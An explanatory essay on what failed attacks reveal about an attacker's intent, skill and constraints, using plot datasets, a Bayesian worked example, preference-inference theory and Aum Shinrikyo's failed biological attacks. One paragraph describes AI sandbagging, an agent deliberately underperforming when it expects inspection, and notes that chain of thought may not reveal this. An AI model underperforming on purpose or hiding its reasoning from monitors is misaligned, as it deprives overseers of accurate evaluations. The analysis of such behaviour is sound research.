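# What a failed attack reveals about an attacker's intent, skill and constraints

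## Four explanations of a failed attack and why the outcome alone cannot choose between them

A failed attack is an attempt that did not achieve what the attacker wanted, whatever the cause. Investigators study failed attacks because the people behind them are often still at large, or have friends who are, and may try again. How they would try again depends on why this attempt failed. The failure alone is consistent with very different attackers, from one who could never have done the harm to one who could have done it at the time but chose to wait.

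Suppose somebody logs in to a hospital's network at two in the morning with a stolen password, sends three requests for the patient records, and gets an error each time. The connection ends after four minutes, and nothing is missing. The session log fits four explanations. The intruder may have wanted the records but not known what form of request the hospital's database accepts. The intruder may have known the right form, but a technician restarted the server during those four minutes. The intruder may have only wanted to find out whether the hospital would notice, and not cared about the records that night. Or the intruder may have known a way round the error but stopped after seeing a monitoring program running.

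The **incompetence reading** is that the attacker wanted to succeed but lacked the skill, knowledge or means. The **interference reading** is that the attacker wanted to succeed and could have, but a defender, a bystander or chance prevented it. If another person prevented it, the attack was foiled. The **probing reading** is that the attacker made the attempt to learn something for a later one, so failure was acceptable or even intended. The **restraint reading** is that the attacker could have gone further but chose not to, either because of moral scruples or because they expected someone to be watching.

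| Reading | Aim | Ability | What to expect next | What raises the risk | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Harm now | Too little | Another botched attempt, or a better one if the attacker has learned | Practice, instruction, better tools, a skilled accomplice | Cutting off materials and teachers |
| Interference | Harm now | Enough | The same method, at a time or place where nobody intervenes | A lapse in the defence, or better luck | Arrest; keeping up the defence that worked |
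| Probing | Information now, harm later | Unknown, possibly high | A different and larger attempt, built on what the attacker learned | Leaving the weakness open after the probe | Changing whatever the attacker saw |
| Restraint | None any longer (scruple), or harm when nobody is watching (caution) | Enough | Nothing more, or a full attempt once the watching stops | The end of monitoring, if the motive was caution | Monitoring that continues, or that the attacker cannot detect |

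Each explanation applies to a single attempt, and a different one may fit the same attacker's next attempt. In 2000 a group in Yemen tried to attack the American warship *The Sullivans* and failed. In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, lists that attempt among the few that failed during execution, which puts it closest to incompetence. That October, in a second attempt described in Crenshaw and LaFree's book *Countering Terrorism*, attackers drove a boat full of explosives into the destroyer *Cole*. An analyst who attributed the first failure to incompetence might have been right about the cause but still have badly underestimated the danger.

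The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Evidence that is twelve times as probable under restraint as under incompetence shifts the odds between them by a factor of twelve, while evidence that is equally probable under both leaves the odds unchanged. Failure is to be expected under each of the four explanations, so the likelihood ratio of the failure alone is close to 1 for every pair. Learning only that the attack failed should therefore leave an investigator's view of the four explanations largely unchanged, and only the details of how it failed can help distinguish between them.

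### How researchers sort real plots

The most careful attempt to sort failures by cause comes from terrorism research. Martha Crenshaw, Dahl and Margaret Wilson collected 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017 for the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) summarises the results. The researchers gave each plot up to four labels:

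- *Completed*: the perpetrators carried their intended actions through to the last stage, whether or not these had the physical effect they wanted.
- *Successful*: the plot achieved the physical action planned, regardless of how many people died or what followed in the long run.
- *Failed*: the plot came to nothing because of something internal to it, either a mechanical mistake or a change of intention.
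- *Foiled*: the plot came to nothing because somebody intervened, whether police, relatives, friends or members of the public.

The labels are independent, so a single plot can have several. A group might kill people at one site (successful), build a second bomb that does not go off (failed) and lose a third to a police raid (foiled). Fifteen of the 121 plots succeeded completely and another ten in part. Intervention wholly or partly stopped 82 per cent of the plots. Only sixteen plots involved a failure in START's narrow sense, and internal failure was the only outcome in six of those.

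These labels match the four explanations poorly. "Foiled" covers interference by people but not by luck. "Failed" covers both the bomber who crossed two wires and the bomber who lost heart on the way to the station, so it combines incompetence with one kind of restraint, even though the two bombers differ in almost everything that matters for forecasting. No label covers probing. A reconnaissance run that went as planned would be recorded, if at all, as failed or foiled.

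Dahl's earlier dataset is more useful here because it separates plots that broke down in the attempt from plots that the plotters called off. It covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, at home and abroad, from 1987 to October 2010. Outside forces thwarted 128, 15 broke down in the attempt, and the plotters called off 9. For the remaining 24, the public record was too thin or too contradictory to establish a cause. The nine include the case of Saajid Badat, who was to set off a second shoe bomb at the same time as Richard Reid but backed out. Dahl notes that such cases rarely become known, though they may not be rare themselves.

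Whether an attack failed depends on what the attacker wanted, so calling it a failure can assume what an investigator hopes to learn from it. On Christmas Day 2009 a man set off a bomb on an airliner and killed nobody. The US National Counterterrorism Center counts this as an attack because the device detonated, but Dahl counts it as a failure because it did no great damage. He also points out that the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which did considerable damage, might count as a failure compared with the destruction the bombers presumably hoped for, and that an attack that hurts nobody might count as a success for an attacker who wanted publicity.

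### What a plot stopped early can show

For 114 of the plots START studied, the public record shows when the authorities or anyone else found out. The researchers distinguish five stages, from first talk of an attack to the moment the attackers are "out the door".

| Stage | Plots that came to light at this stage | Plots that got no further than this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the intent | 61 | 14 |
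| Acquiring the means | 13 | 30 |
| Practice and training | 1 | 2 |
| Plan laid out | 6 | 26 |
| Carrying it out | 30 | 42 |
| After the fact | 3 | – |

Of the 114 plots, 61 came to light while the plotters were still only talking. Thirteen of those 61 ended at that stage, and another 21 ended while the plotters were looking for weapons or materials. Across all 114 plots, 44 ended before anybody had reached the point of training or fixing a plan. In such cases there is usually evidence of intent, because the talk gave the plot away, but almost no evidence of skill. If a man is arrested while shopping for chemicals, for example, nobody can say whether he would have mixed them correctly.

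The Fort Dix case, which Dahl describes at length, shows that a failed plot can leave much more evidence of stated intent than of capability. In January 2006 several men went to a shop in New Jersey to have a disc made from a video of themselves firing weapons. A shop assistant watched the video and called the police. The FBI placed two informants among the men and followed the group for fifteen months, until two of the men came to an informant's flat to buy AK-47 and M-16 rifles. A jury later convicted five men of conspiring to kill soldiers. The recordings leave little doubt about what the men said they wanted to do, but the evidence that they could have done it consists of paintball, some shooting practice and a plan involving a pizza delivery route.

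An early arrest can also establish that suspects had training while leaving their intent open. Six men from Lackawanna, near Buffalo, went to an Al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan in 2001 and learned to handle rifles, explosives and rocket-propelled grenade launchers. The FBI arrested them in September 2002, but investigators found no firm evidence that they meant to commit any act of terrorism, and several observers considered the case government overkill. The rule that an early arrest shows intent and leaves skill open therefore holds in the usual case, where the authorities have discovered a plan, but not where they have discovered only an association with a terrorist group.

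Stings make a failed attack even harder to interpret. Twelve of the 61 plots that surfaced as talk still reached the final stage, and in most of these undercover officers supplied weapons that could not work and waited for the suspect to press the button or collect the guns. Such an attack is certain to fail whatever the suspect's ability, so its failure is no evidence that the suspect lacks skill. Pressing the button, however, is strong evidence against restraint, at least the kind that comes from scruple. Whether the suspect would have got that far without the officers' help remains in dispute, and START acknowledges the criticism that some stings amount to entrapment.

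How far a plot gets thus depends partly on when the police decide to intervene. Dahl observes that in the first years after September 2001, American investigators tended to move in quickly and sometimes brought weak cases as a result. Later, they let suspects continue until there was enough evidence to prosecute. The same plotters would have been stopped at an early stage in 2002 and a late one in 2007 because the FBI waited longer, so the stage a plot reached is not a reliable measure of the plotters' competence.

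The largest gap in these data is the plots that nobody noticed. Both datasets rely on news reports, court records and official statements. A plot broken up by an informant ends in a trial that produces hundreds of pages of records, while a plotter who gives up because the chemistry is too hard, or who has second thoughts, leaves none. Interference is therefore much more common among recorded failures than among all failures, by an unknown amount. Dahl's figures (128 thwarted out of 176, or 73 per cent) should not be read as the chance that interference explains a newly discovered failure.

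Dahl also acknowledges as a limitation that he studied only unsuccessful plots. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public played a part in 66 of the 89 plots thwarted inside the United States, but he cannot say how often they were present when an attack succeeded, which we would also need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

An investigator can set the outcome aside and still make progress using the details of the attack, as the hospital example shows. All the numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning and how sensitive it is to the values chosen.

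Before looking closely, the hospital's security staff give incompetence a probability of 0.50, interference 0.25, restraint 0.15 and probing 0.10. Their figure for interference is far below Dahl's 73 per cent because nobody at the hospital knows of any intervention, which leaves only chance and the automatic defences. Then they discover that the intruder also had an administrator's key that opens the patient records. The intruder had used the key on another server the day before, and so knew that it worked, but did not use it during those four minutes.

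How probable is that under each reading? A bungler with a working key in hand would nearly always have tried it once the errors started: say 0.05. An intruder cut short by a restart may not have got round to it: 0.10. Someone probing might well save the key for the real attempt, since using it would tell the hospital that it was stolen: 0.30. Someone holding back would leave it alone more often than not: 0.60. Bayes' rule then says to multiply each prior probability by the matching likelihood and divide by the total:

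P(reading | evidence) = P(evidence | reading) × P(reading) ÷ 0.17

where 0.17 is the sum of the four products.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the unused key | Product | Posterior | Chance of a harmful second attempt once monitoring ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Interference | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Probing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
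| Restraint | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.53 | 0.8 |

Restraint initially seemed unlikely, but is now slightly more likely than not. Weighting the chances in the last column by the prior gives a forecast of 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.33, while weighting them by the posterior gives about 0.60. The estimated danger has nearly doubled even though the intruder did less than they could have.

That result depends mostly on two inputs. One is the assumption that the intruder knew the key worked. If the intruder had never tried it, an incompetent one might easily have failed to realise what it opened, and the likelihood under incompetence would be closer to 0.30 than 0.05. Incompetence would then remain the most probable explanation at 0.51, restraint would reach only 0.31, and the overall risk would be 0.39. An unused tool is strong evidence of restraint only when there is independent proof that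 the attacker knew what it could do.

The other is the 0.8 for restraint, which assumes that the intruder held back for fear of being caught. An intruder who stopped out of pity for the patients would not come back when the monitoring ended. If 0.8 is replaced with 0.05, the overall risk is 0.22 before the key is discovered and 0.21 after, so the discovery that nearly doubled the risk under the original figure now barely changes it. The forecast depends mostly on whether the intruder stopped out of pity or fear, and an unused key does not help distinguish the two. Criminal law also treats people who stop voluntarily as a separate problem.

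### Why behaviour underdetermines aim

The likelihoods in the example came from assumptions about what bunglers and cautious intruders do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can replace such assumptions, even with the usual preference for simple explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent with a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation and so represents what the agent wants. The agent also has a planner p, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which is a complete list of what the agent will do in every situation. The planner accounts for all the agent's skill and mistakes. Together, the planner and reward function determine the agent's behaviour, written p(R) = π. An observer sees π and wants to recover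 R. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer already knows the entire policy and the environment, so further observation could add nothing.

The opening result is almost trivial. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, since a planner can return π whatever reward function it is given. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any aim, as long as we can assume a suitable kind of irrationality.

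Choosing the simplest combination does not rule out the absurd ones. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair (p, R), a standard way of making Occam's razor precise. It then gives three useless pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. In the first, the agent wants nothing and just happens to behave as it does. In the second, it is perfectly rational and wants only to perform exactly the actions it performs. In the third, it is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option by its own standards, and its wishes are the reverse of those in the second pair. All three can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so no pair can be much shorter.

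For failed attacks the part about opposite aims matters more. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Suppose that R rewards stealing the patient records and that p is a highly skilled planner. Now compare two intruders:

- The skilled intruder who wants to fail has planner p and reward −R. Their behaviour is p(−R).
- The clumsy intruder who wants to succeed has planner −p and reward R. Their behaviour is −p(R), which by definition is p(−R).

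The two programs produce the same keystrokes at the same moments in every possible situation, so no record of behaviour, however long, can favour one explanation over the other. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the programs differ by a pair of minus signs and neither is noticeably simpler.

An observer would rightly be suspicious of the clumsy intruder here, because ordinary bunglers make scattered mistakes and do not choose the worst available move every time. But that suspicion relies on knowing what ordinary bunglers are like, which is an assumption about planners that does not come from the attack itself. According to the theorem, some such assumption is always necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and infer that people must share many of them, since people's judgments of one another's aims so often agree.

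The result is limited to programming languages that can express operations such as a double negation briefly, and what makes a language "reasonable" in this sense is an old open question. The authors also conjecture that the explanation a human judge would endorse is more complicated than the useless ones. One of their arguments is that a true account would have to quantify many separate human biases.

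Two explanations that fit an agent's whole policy make the same predictions about everything the agent will ever do, so a person who cared only about forecasting could ignore the difference. But no investigator has a whole policy, and the hospital has only four minutes of one. Explanations that fit those four minutes can make different predictions once something changes, such as when the monitoring stops or the intruder finds a better manual, and further observation then helps. Interference is also easier to deal with than the other explanations because it concerns the environment more than the mind, for example whether somebody restarted the server at 2.03. The theorem matters most for the choice between incompetence and deliberate failure.

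### What it takes to infer a goal from a failure

People often infer goals from failures, and so do some computer programs. Their inferences depend on what they assume.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a system that infers an agent's goal from its actions, even when the agent makes mistakes. Earlier methods mostly treated mistakes as random noise in the choice of actions, whereas this system models them as a result of limited planning. Its model agent considers possibilities only up to a randomly drawn limit, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out. The system simulates many such agents pursuing each goal on a list of possible goals, and gives more weight to the simulated agents whose steps match the real agent's.

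One of their test worlds is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. In one run, the agent uses its first key on the first door blocking the way to the blue gem. This brings it closer, but it hasn't realised that it needed to collect two other keys to get all the way there, and it can now never reach the gem. The program still infers that the agent wants the blue gem. It had already ruled out the red gem because the agent walked straight past that gem's door, and unlocking the door it chose makes sense only for a short-sighted agent that wants the blue one. Over ten such runs, six of them flawed or failed, the program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for an older method that assumes noisy actions.

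Another test world resembles the hospital example. An intruder attacks up to ten servers with one of twenty possible goals, such as stealing data or vandalising particular machines. Halfway through a run, the program ranked the true goal first 87 per cent of the time. The older method did no better than chance, although a version that was given the full runs in advance reached 100 per cent.

These are good results, but they depend on conditions, most of which the paper states. The list of goals is finite and written in advance. Every goal is final, meaning wanted for its own sake, so the model leaves out probing, in which an attacker makes one attempt to gather information for the next. The agent always sincerely pursues one of the listed goals, as well as its limited foresight allows. The program would therefore never select restraint from the four explanations, because nothing on its list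 corresponds to it. The 87 per cent measures how well the program can tell which harm an intruder is after, assuming the intruder is after some harm and is trying to achieve it.

Small children seem to grant the same thing. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with an unfamiliar toy. For example, the adult pulled at the ends of a small dumbbell, but a hand slipped off each time. The adult showed no disappointment and said nothing about the task. Then the child got the toy. There were five toys and ten children in each group. Children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 80 per cent of trials, about the same as those who had seen it done properly (76 per cent). The figure was 24 per cent among children who had seen no demonstration and 20 per cent among those who had watched the adult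 handle the toys in other ways. In a second experiment, with sixty children and only the dumbbell, 60 per cent of those who saw a person's hands slip off it pulled it apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw mechanical pincers make the same movements.

Not everyone accepts that the children were reading intentions. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested whether children might work out what to do from the toys themselves. When they counted everything the children did within twenty seconds, children who had only seen what the objects could do, or had only seen the relevant parts close together, produced the target act as often as children who had watched a full demonstration. So some of the effect in the first experiment may come from the toys. The contrast between hands and pincers is harder to explain by the toys, though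 a machine may differ from a person in other ways that matter to a toddler.

Meltzoff explains in a footnote that the adult was working for the experimenter and only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. He was able to do it and failed on purpose, but the children thought he was really trying and his grip had slipped. Children are usually right to assume that people mean to do what they almost do, but someone staging a failure would exploit that assumption.

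### Looking inside the agent

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch another way to tell explanations apart. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. She stays in, either because she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his confidence that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same move, so her behaviour in that hand cannot distinguish them, but her reasoning could. If the procedure in her head estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when that chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and stays in when it is low, she wants to flatter him. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the procedure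 really mean what their labels suggest.

Nobody can look inside a human attacker in this way, but something a little like it is possible with artificial intelligence. A language model is a program that produces text, which its developers train on very large amounts of writing. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Its transcript records the actions and results of one run and, where available, the reasoning that the model wrote before acting or answering, called its chain of thought. An investigator may find that the agent mentioned an expected inspection immediately before leaving out a step, which is better evidence than a burglar leaves. Still, a chain of thought is closer to notes that Alice writes during the game than to the procedure in her head. It may not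 reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour, and its absence proves little. These limits matter when investigators suspect sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test.

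## Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried for five years to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons. No one is known to have contracted botulism or anthrax from these attempts. In 1994 and 1995, the group killed 21 people in two attacks with sarin, a nerve agent. Because we know what the group went on to do, the case is useful for checking what an investigator could have inferred from the failures.

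Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, started the group as a Tokyo yoga school in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 followers, and his inner circle had murdered a member who wanted to leave, a lawyer investigating the group, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. He received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes, decided that the public was not worth saving, and ordered four lieutenants to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, a paralysing poison.

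The fullest account of what followed is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed members and former members, some of them on death row, between 2008 and 2012. Their main informant on the weapons was Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to speak to them. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most and were not recorded. Danzig and colleagues believed that most of the informants were candid, but noted that each had a motive to say he had only followed orders.

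### Five years of attempts

The main attempts, as Danzig and colleagues date them, were these:

| When | Weapon | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–July 1990 | Botulinum | Two US naval bases, Narita airport, parliament, the Imperial Palace, a rival religious group | No effect; nobody noticed |
| Summer 1993 | Anthrax | A royal wedding parade; the area around Aum's building in Kameido, Tokyo | The sprayer broke down; neighbours complained of a smell |
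| July–August 1993 | Anthrax | Tokyo | No effect |
| November 1993 | Botulinum and sarin | Daisaku Ikeda, head of the rival group Soka Gakkai | No effect |
| December 1993 | Sarin | Ikeda again | The attackers' truck caught fire and one of them was badly poisoned |
| June 1994 | Sarin | Judges in the city of Matsumoto | 8 dead, 200 injured; the judges survived |
| November 1994 | Botulinum | Taro Takimoto, a lawyer who opposed the group | No effect |
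| December 1994 | VX, another nerve agent | An office worker whom Aum took for a police informer | He died |
| 15 March 1995 | Botulinum | Kasumigaseki underground station, Tokyo | No effect |
| 20 March 1995 | Sarin | The Tokyo subway | 13 dead, about 6,000 treated in hospital |

Asahara expected the 1990 releases to cause a catastrophe. He announced that outsiders were beyond saving and told followers to escape the coming disaster by attending a three-day seminar on Ishigaki, an island in Japan's far south. About a thousand people went, and many of them became monks and nuns. In Tokyo, members released the liquid between twenty and forty times, and nobody fell ill. The leaders variously blamed weak toxin, faulty equipment and the wind.

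That October the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about Aum's chemical and biological weapons programme, but the arrests interrupted it because the group assumed a raid was coming and destroyed all trace of the work.

When the programme resumed in 1992, Endo turned to anthrax. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs the best-documented release from local records. On 29 June 1993 five residents of Kameido complained of a foul smell from Aum's eight-storey headquarters. The next day there were 41 complaints, some of nausea and vomiting. Officials asked to inspect the building, but members refused. On 1 July a mist came off the roof and officials received 118 complaints. They photographed the mist, then collected and refrigerated some of the dark fluid that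 had run down the side of the building. The next morning Asahara gave in to the neighbours and agreed to stop and move out. Officials got inside on 16 July and found black stains on the walls and no equipment.

Nobody tested the fluid for microbes. The officials had looked for a health risk, found only a nuisance, and had no reason to suspect a religious group of germ warfare. In May 1996, at Asahara's arraignment, the public learned what the mist had been. Members testified that they had wanted an anthrax epidemic to set off a world war and leave Asahara ruling the world.

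The number of failed attacks is uncertain. In a letter to Danzig, Nakagawa pointed out that the 1990 releases could be described as twenty to forty attacks, as a single series, or as no attack at all, because the liquid contained no working toxin. He counted any use of a weapon as an attack, whether or not it worked, and treated repeated use of the same product against the same target as one attack. Leaving out attempts with a harmless product would discard most of the evidence of what the group was trying to do.

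### The turn to sarin

By August 1993, Nakagawa recalled, Asahara was losing interest in Endo's biological weapons and putting more emphasis on chemical ones. Asahara explained the failures by theorizing that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, was responsible for the chemical work and made the group's first sarin in July 1993.

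The early sarin attacks went as badly as the biological ones. Before the second attempt on Ikeda, a member warned Hideo Murai, the senior leader in charge, that the truck would catch fire. Murai ignored the warning, and the truck caught fire. Six months later the group had a better truck, which members drove to Matsumoto on the night of 27 June 1994 to kill judges who were about to rule in a lawsuit against Aum. A light breeze carried the gas to nearby flats and houses. The local police found weedkiller in one victim's home and focused their investigation on him.

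Interference did later limit the damage from an attack, but it did not prevent the attack. On 1 January 1995 newspapers reported that investigators had found traces of sarin compounds near Aum's main compound. The leaders ordered Nakagawa to destroy the stock of about twenty litres. In March they learned that the police would raid the group on the 22nd, and they decided to attack first. Tsuchiya had to make a new batch hurriedly, and it was about half as strong as the sarin used at Matsumoto. On 20 March five members released it on trains that ran past police headquarters.

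Counts of the Tokyo casualties differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* repeats a US State Department figure of twelve dead, while Danzig and colleagues count thirteen. The latest official figure for the injured is 6,252, mostly people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm, and are fairly sure the attack would have killed many more people if the group had kept its purer stock.

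### Why the biological attempts failed

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, starts from the puzzle of why a rich organisation with committed staff failed. Danzig and colleagues offer several causes, which are worth separating because they don't all have the same implications for what the group might do next.

Endo lacked practical experience. He had trained as a virologist but was working with bacteria, which behave differently and which he seems to have known mainly from books. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying at the study's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". A chemist can get much further by reading, as Tsuchiya did. Tsuchiya could also find out quickly whether a batch was any good, which Endo could never do reliably.

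Aum's organisation made this worse. To keep the work secret, the leaders did nearly all of it themselves and chose only people they trusted, so they could not recruit anyone who knew the subject. Rank depended on religious standing. Endo's high standing kept his programme going through repeated failures. Tsuchiya ranked low and had to accept inferior methods from superiors who, he said, understood no chemistry. Asahara set impossible deadlines and changed his mind according to his mood. Nobody outside the circle could give a second opinion, so the leaders never established what was going wrong. Endo kept insisting that his anthrax was sound and that the sprayer had killed it.

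Aum kept releasing its botulinum product and anthrax despite plenty of signs that neither worked. Nakagawa tested the botulinum product on two or three thousand mice and found no toxic effect, though some died for unclear reasons. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no symptoms. Nakagawa and another leader separately told Danzig that they had accidentally inhaled the anthrax, stayed well, and begun to have doubts.

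Aum would not order bacteria from a scientific collection because it feared investigators could trace the order. It looked for botulinum in the wild instead, and may never have found a strain that made much toxin. For anthrax, it ended up with an animal vaccine.

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Philipp Bleek, a political scientist who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, calls the failure overdetermined, since any one of several faults would have caused it. That is reassuring in one way, because a group in this position has to fix every fault before it can hurt anyone. But it also means that nobody can tell from the failure how good the group was at any particular step. Danzig and colleagues and Aum's surviving leaders still do not know whether Endo once had a dangerous strain of anthrax and lost it, or never had one.

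### The Kameido strain

In November 1999, after long negotiation, the local authorities released the only remaining sample from Kameido, a test tube holding about half a teaspoon of fluid. A laboratory at Northern Arizona University grew bacteria from it and compared the genetic markers of 48 colonies. All 48 were anthrax, and all matched the strain used commercially in Japan to vaccinate animals, which is generally harmless to healthy people. Paul Keim's group published the match in 2001. A 2004 paper by Takahashi and colleagues also reported a search for victims. Researchers telephoned 39 medical facilities that served the worst-affected area, home to about 7,000 people, and no doctor remembered a case of anthrax or an unexplained serious lung illness. A telephone survey six years after the attack could easily have missed cases, but there were probably none, given the strain.

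Aum's use of a vaccine strain is enough to explain why nobody caught anthrax. *Anthrax revisited*, a later review, attributes the failure to the strain alone, while Takahashi and colleagues also cite the poor quality of the liquid and the equipment. It is harder to say why Aum sprayed a vaccine strain over its neighbours. Writers on the case have suggested that somebody made a mistake when obtaining the strain, that the release was a rehearsal, that a member sabotaged the programme, or that Aum could get nothing better. We would expect the laboratory to find the same bacteria in all four cases, so the genetic result, though strong, barely helps to distinguish them, and other evidence is needed.

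The error theory is hard to reconcile with the testimony. Nakagawa and Fumihiro Joyu, another senior member, indicated that everyone involved knew it was a vaccine strain. They also believed that Endo had used "genetic engineering" to make it lethal. Joyu remembered Endo inviting him to look at the proof through a microscope. The two men could have excused themselves by saying they knew the strain was harmless. They said instead that they had thought it deadly, which counts against them and makes their story easier to believe. But it was Endo who obtained the strain, and he has not given his account.

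Aum's behaviour fits badly with the idea that the Kameido release was a rehearsal. The possibility matters for forecasting because it would mean that Aum was probing rather than incompetent, and a harmless strain is what a careful attacker would choose for a trial run. But the group vaccinated the members who worked directly with the anthrax, a strange precaution if they all thought it harmless. Over the next two months they made perhaps ten to twenty further releases in Tokyo and switched from a liquid to a powder, which suggests they were trying to fix a problem. Asahara's complaint about American trickery also suggests that he had expected results. Aum could still have rehearsed on the roof at Kameido and made real attempts elsewhere, but the members who described their aim in court said it was to cause an epidemic.

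Sabotage would have required someone to secretly swap a dangerous strain for a safe one, so it could not have happened if everyone already knew that the group was using a vaccine strain.

The remaining explanation is lack of access, which fits the most evidence, though I would not call it proven. Nakagawa said that Endo tried to steal a strain from a laboratory, failed, and then turned to a sympathiser outside the group. Danzig and colleagues suspect this was a contact at Obihiro, the agricultural university where Endo had studied. At their request, Keim re-examined the sample in 2010 and found its genome extremely similar to that of the vaccine strain Obihiro had kept. They treat this as a hint, since other places had the same strain. On this account, Endo took the strain available to him and tried to improve it. The Kameido bacteria lacked the improvement, so he either failed, lost it later,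 or misled his colleagues. Bleek thinks the task was almost certainly beyond them.

If officials had cultured the fluid in July 1993, they would have found anthrax in the mist from a building whose occupants had refused an inspection, and that alone should have led to a serious investigation. But without testimony, they might have taken a harmless strain for a trial run, or even an accident with a veterinary product, rather than a failed massacre. They might also have struggled to act on the finding. According to a 2001 newspaper comment reprinted by CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, prosecutors could not pursue the anthrax release because Japan had no law against it.

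### The cases at Kasumigaseki station

On 15 March 1995, five days before the sarin attack, Aum members left three cases at Kasumigaseki station that were supposed to release botulinum toxin. Nobody was hurt. One story is that the member responsible for filling the devices had a crisis of conscience and left the toxin out.

The story that a member secretly emptied the devices is poorly sourced. Danzig and colleagues, in both their chronology and their narrative, record an ordinary release of toxin that the group had made shortly before. Bleek counts a subway station among the places that Aum attacked with its own product. None of these passages mentions a member who held back. Danzig and colleagues also report finding no case of a leader hesitating to use pathogens or chemicals, or to kill at random. This is weak evidence against the story, because they spoke to only a few people and a member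 who had emptied the devices would have had good reason to keep quiet. Without a named witness or a court record, the story should count as unconfirmed.

The cases at the station may have been empty, but the outcome could not have shown whether they were. Aum's botulinum had failed to harm anyone in five years, so the cases would very likely have been harmless whatever the member put in them.

A member with scruples would also have had good reason to make restraint look like a malfunction, because open refusal was dangerous and equipment broke down all the time. One follower testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime so that they watched each other. Members had strangled a man in 1989 for wanting to leave. When Nakagawa became depressed after the murder of the lawyer's family, Asahara locked him in a tiny cell for a month with recordings of sermons playing day and night.

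The four readings can therefore apply to different people in the same attempt. If the story is true, restraint explains one member's actions but is not evidence of Aum's intentions, which were to cause a massacre. Anyone who took the three harmless briefcases as a sign that the group was becoming reluctant to attack would have been proved wrong within the week. An investigator who blamed only incompetence could have missed the one member who might have been willing to talk.

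### What the failures could have told an investigator

By the end of 1993, anyone who knew of Aum's failures could see that it wanted to kill a great many people and was not going to stop. After botulinum failed, it tried anthrax, after the liquid failed, it tried a powder, and after the first sarin truck burned, it built a better one. Danzig and colleagues conclude that failures like these are a warning, and Bleek also thinks failed attacks may be signs of successful ones to come. I think they are right about Aum, but it is only one group, and researchers took an interest in its failures largely because it later succeeded. Dahl's work on abandoned plots suggests that groups that fail twice and give up leave much less to study.

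The failures revealed much less about ability. They showed that Endo could not make a biological weapon, but they were little evidence of whether Tsuchiya, who had different training and needed materials that were easier to obtain, could make a chemical one. The group's bad organisation also affected its chemical programme, leading to a truck that caught fire, a sarin factory that never worked properly, and a rushed final batch. An investigator who separated Endo's lack of skill from the group's bad organisation might therefore have predicted a clumsy chemical attack, while one who concluded that Aum was simply incompetent would have predicted none.

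Danzig and colleagues argue that an observer's view of Aum would have depended on which weapons programme they saw. Someone who knew only of the nuclear plans, which included prospecting for uranium in Australia, would have thought the group malevolent but basically harmless, while someone who saw only the chemical programme would have thought it formidable. Someone who saw only the biological programme would have concluded that the group had the will and some ability but no results, and would have expected that to continue. Tsuchiya made his first few grams of sarin in July 1993, the same month that officials found only stains on the walls at Kameido.

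## The London bombs of 21 July 2005: a failure the defendants called deliberate

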